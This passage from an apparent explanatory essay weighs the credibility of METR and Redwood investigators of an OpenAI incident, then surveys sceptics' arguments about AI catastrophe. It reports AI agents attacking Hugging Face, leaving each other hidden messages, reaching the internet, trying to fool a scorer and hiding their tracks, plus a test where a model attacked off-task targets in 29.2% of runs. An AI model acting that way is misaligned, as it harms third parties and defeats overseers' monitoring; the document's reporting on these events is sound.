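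### Can we trust the investigators?

The obvious objection is that the investigators belong to the network that critics accuse. Coefficient Giving funds Redwood, and METR lists the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Longview Philanthropy among its funders. METR says it takes no money from frontier labs or their employees, but it uses free access to the labs' models. The investigators estimate that they used about $400,000 worth of this access for their report.

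Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted* describes a more specific charge, which the site did not verify. The blogger Kevin Bass argued that Dustin Moskovitz's stake in Anthropic helps fund METR, which then evaluates Anthropic. Moskovitz says the shares are all in his foundation and don't benefit him personally. But the foundation will have more to give away if Anthropic does well, so the worry about METR's reviews of Anthropic is reasonable.

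The bias towards Anthropic that critics suspect would lead METR to make OpenAI look bad in the Hugging Face report. But OpenAI chose the investigators, and its own account agrees with theirs about the message board, the attempts to fool the scorer and the attack. The investigators' funding is therefore a poor reason to doubt that these events happened.

The report has other weaknesses that deserve more attention than the donors. It is the work of three people, two from METR and one from Redwood on contract to METR, so it doesn't count as two separate investigations. They spent six days at OpenAI, which decided what period they could examine and could remove any information that wasn't public. They state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions beyond what they disclose. They also admit that they used AI agents, which were often unreliable, to read transcripts too long for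 people to get through. They knew that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators in. All of these except the unreliable agents would tend to make the report too kind to OpenAI, not too alarming.

Nor does the case depend on this attack alone, since Anthropic has disclosed break-ins by its own models.

Government testers are in a better position, because they have no shares in the labs and don't need donations. In September 2026 The Next Web reported on tests that Britain's AI Security Institute ran on GPT-6 Astra before its release. With OpenAI's cybersecurity filters switched off, the model attacked targets outside its task without being asked in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The test was a simulation, so it measures what the model tends to do without safeguards, not what customers would see. The institute is one of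 METR's funders, so the two aren't completely separate, but the money goes from the government to the nonprofit.

### Sceptics who don't need a hoax

Many people doubt that AI will cause a catastrophe but don't accuse anyone of lying. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, told Scripps News in *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* that scientific claims must be falsifiable, and that predictions of doom are too vague to prove or disprove. This is a fair complaint about a bare number like "10%", but less fair to the argument behind it, because people can test the steps of the argument separately. For example, a prediction that agents would never hide their tracks without being told to would have been proved wrong in July.

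Eric Xing, who has doctorates in both microbiology and computer science, disputes one proposed route to extinction, a deadly virus designed on a computer. He says a design isn't enough, because making the virus depends on the right temperature, order and surroundings, and a single mistake ruins it. If biology were that easy, he argues, drug design would be too. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project finds it conceivable that a clever enough system could trick people into doing the laboratory work. Even then, the experiments could fail. Xing's argument makes this route less likely, but it doesn't apply to others.

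Researchers also disagree about whether AI can improve itself too fast for people to keep up. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers from frontier companies and universities and found them divided. Some existing systems can already rewrite parts of themselves and test the results, but *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* notes that this doesn't show the improvement would keep accelerating. Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute quoted by Swoboda and colleagues, thinks a superintelligent system would care about human values, such as the belief that killing everyone is wrong. Those who worry reply that a system could understand those values without caring about them.

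Coxon says that the people building AI think it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. thezvi, who shares the concern, accepts that people who make such forecasts should lose some credibility if nothing happens by then, but not all of it, because they said only that it could happen.

Perhaps the most practical objection is that people will have several chances to step in before anything irreversible happens. Swoboda and colleagues call this the Checkpoints for Intervention Argument. The Hugging Face attack partly supports it, because OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July and staff started shutting the agents down. But OpenAI had missed a checkpoint seven weeks earlier, in late May, when one of its teams noticed agents leaving each other messages and reaching the internet. The people who dealt with a related security problem on 5 July did not know what that meant.
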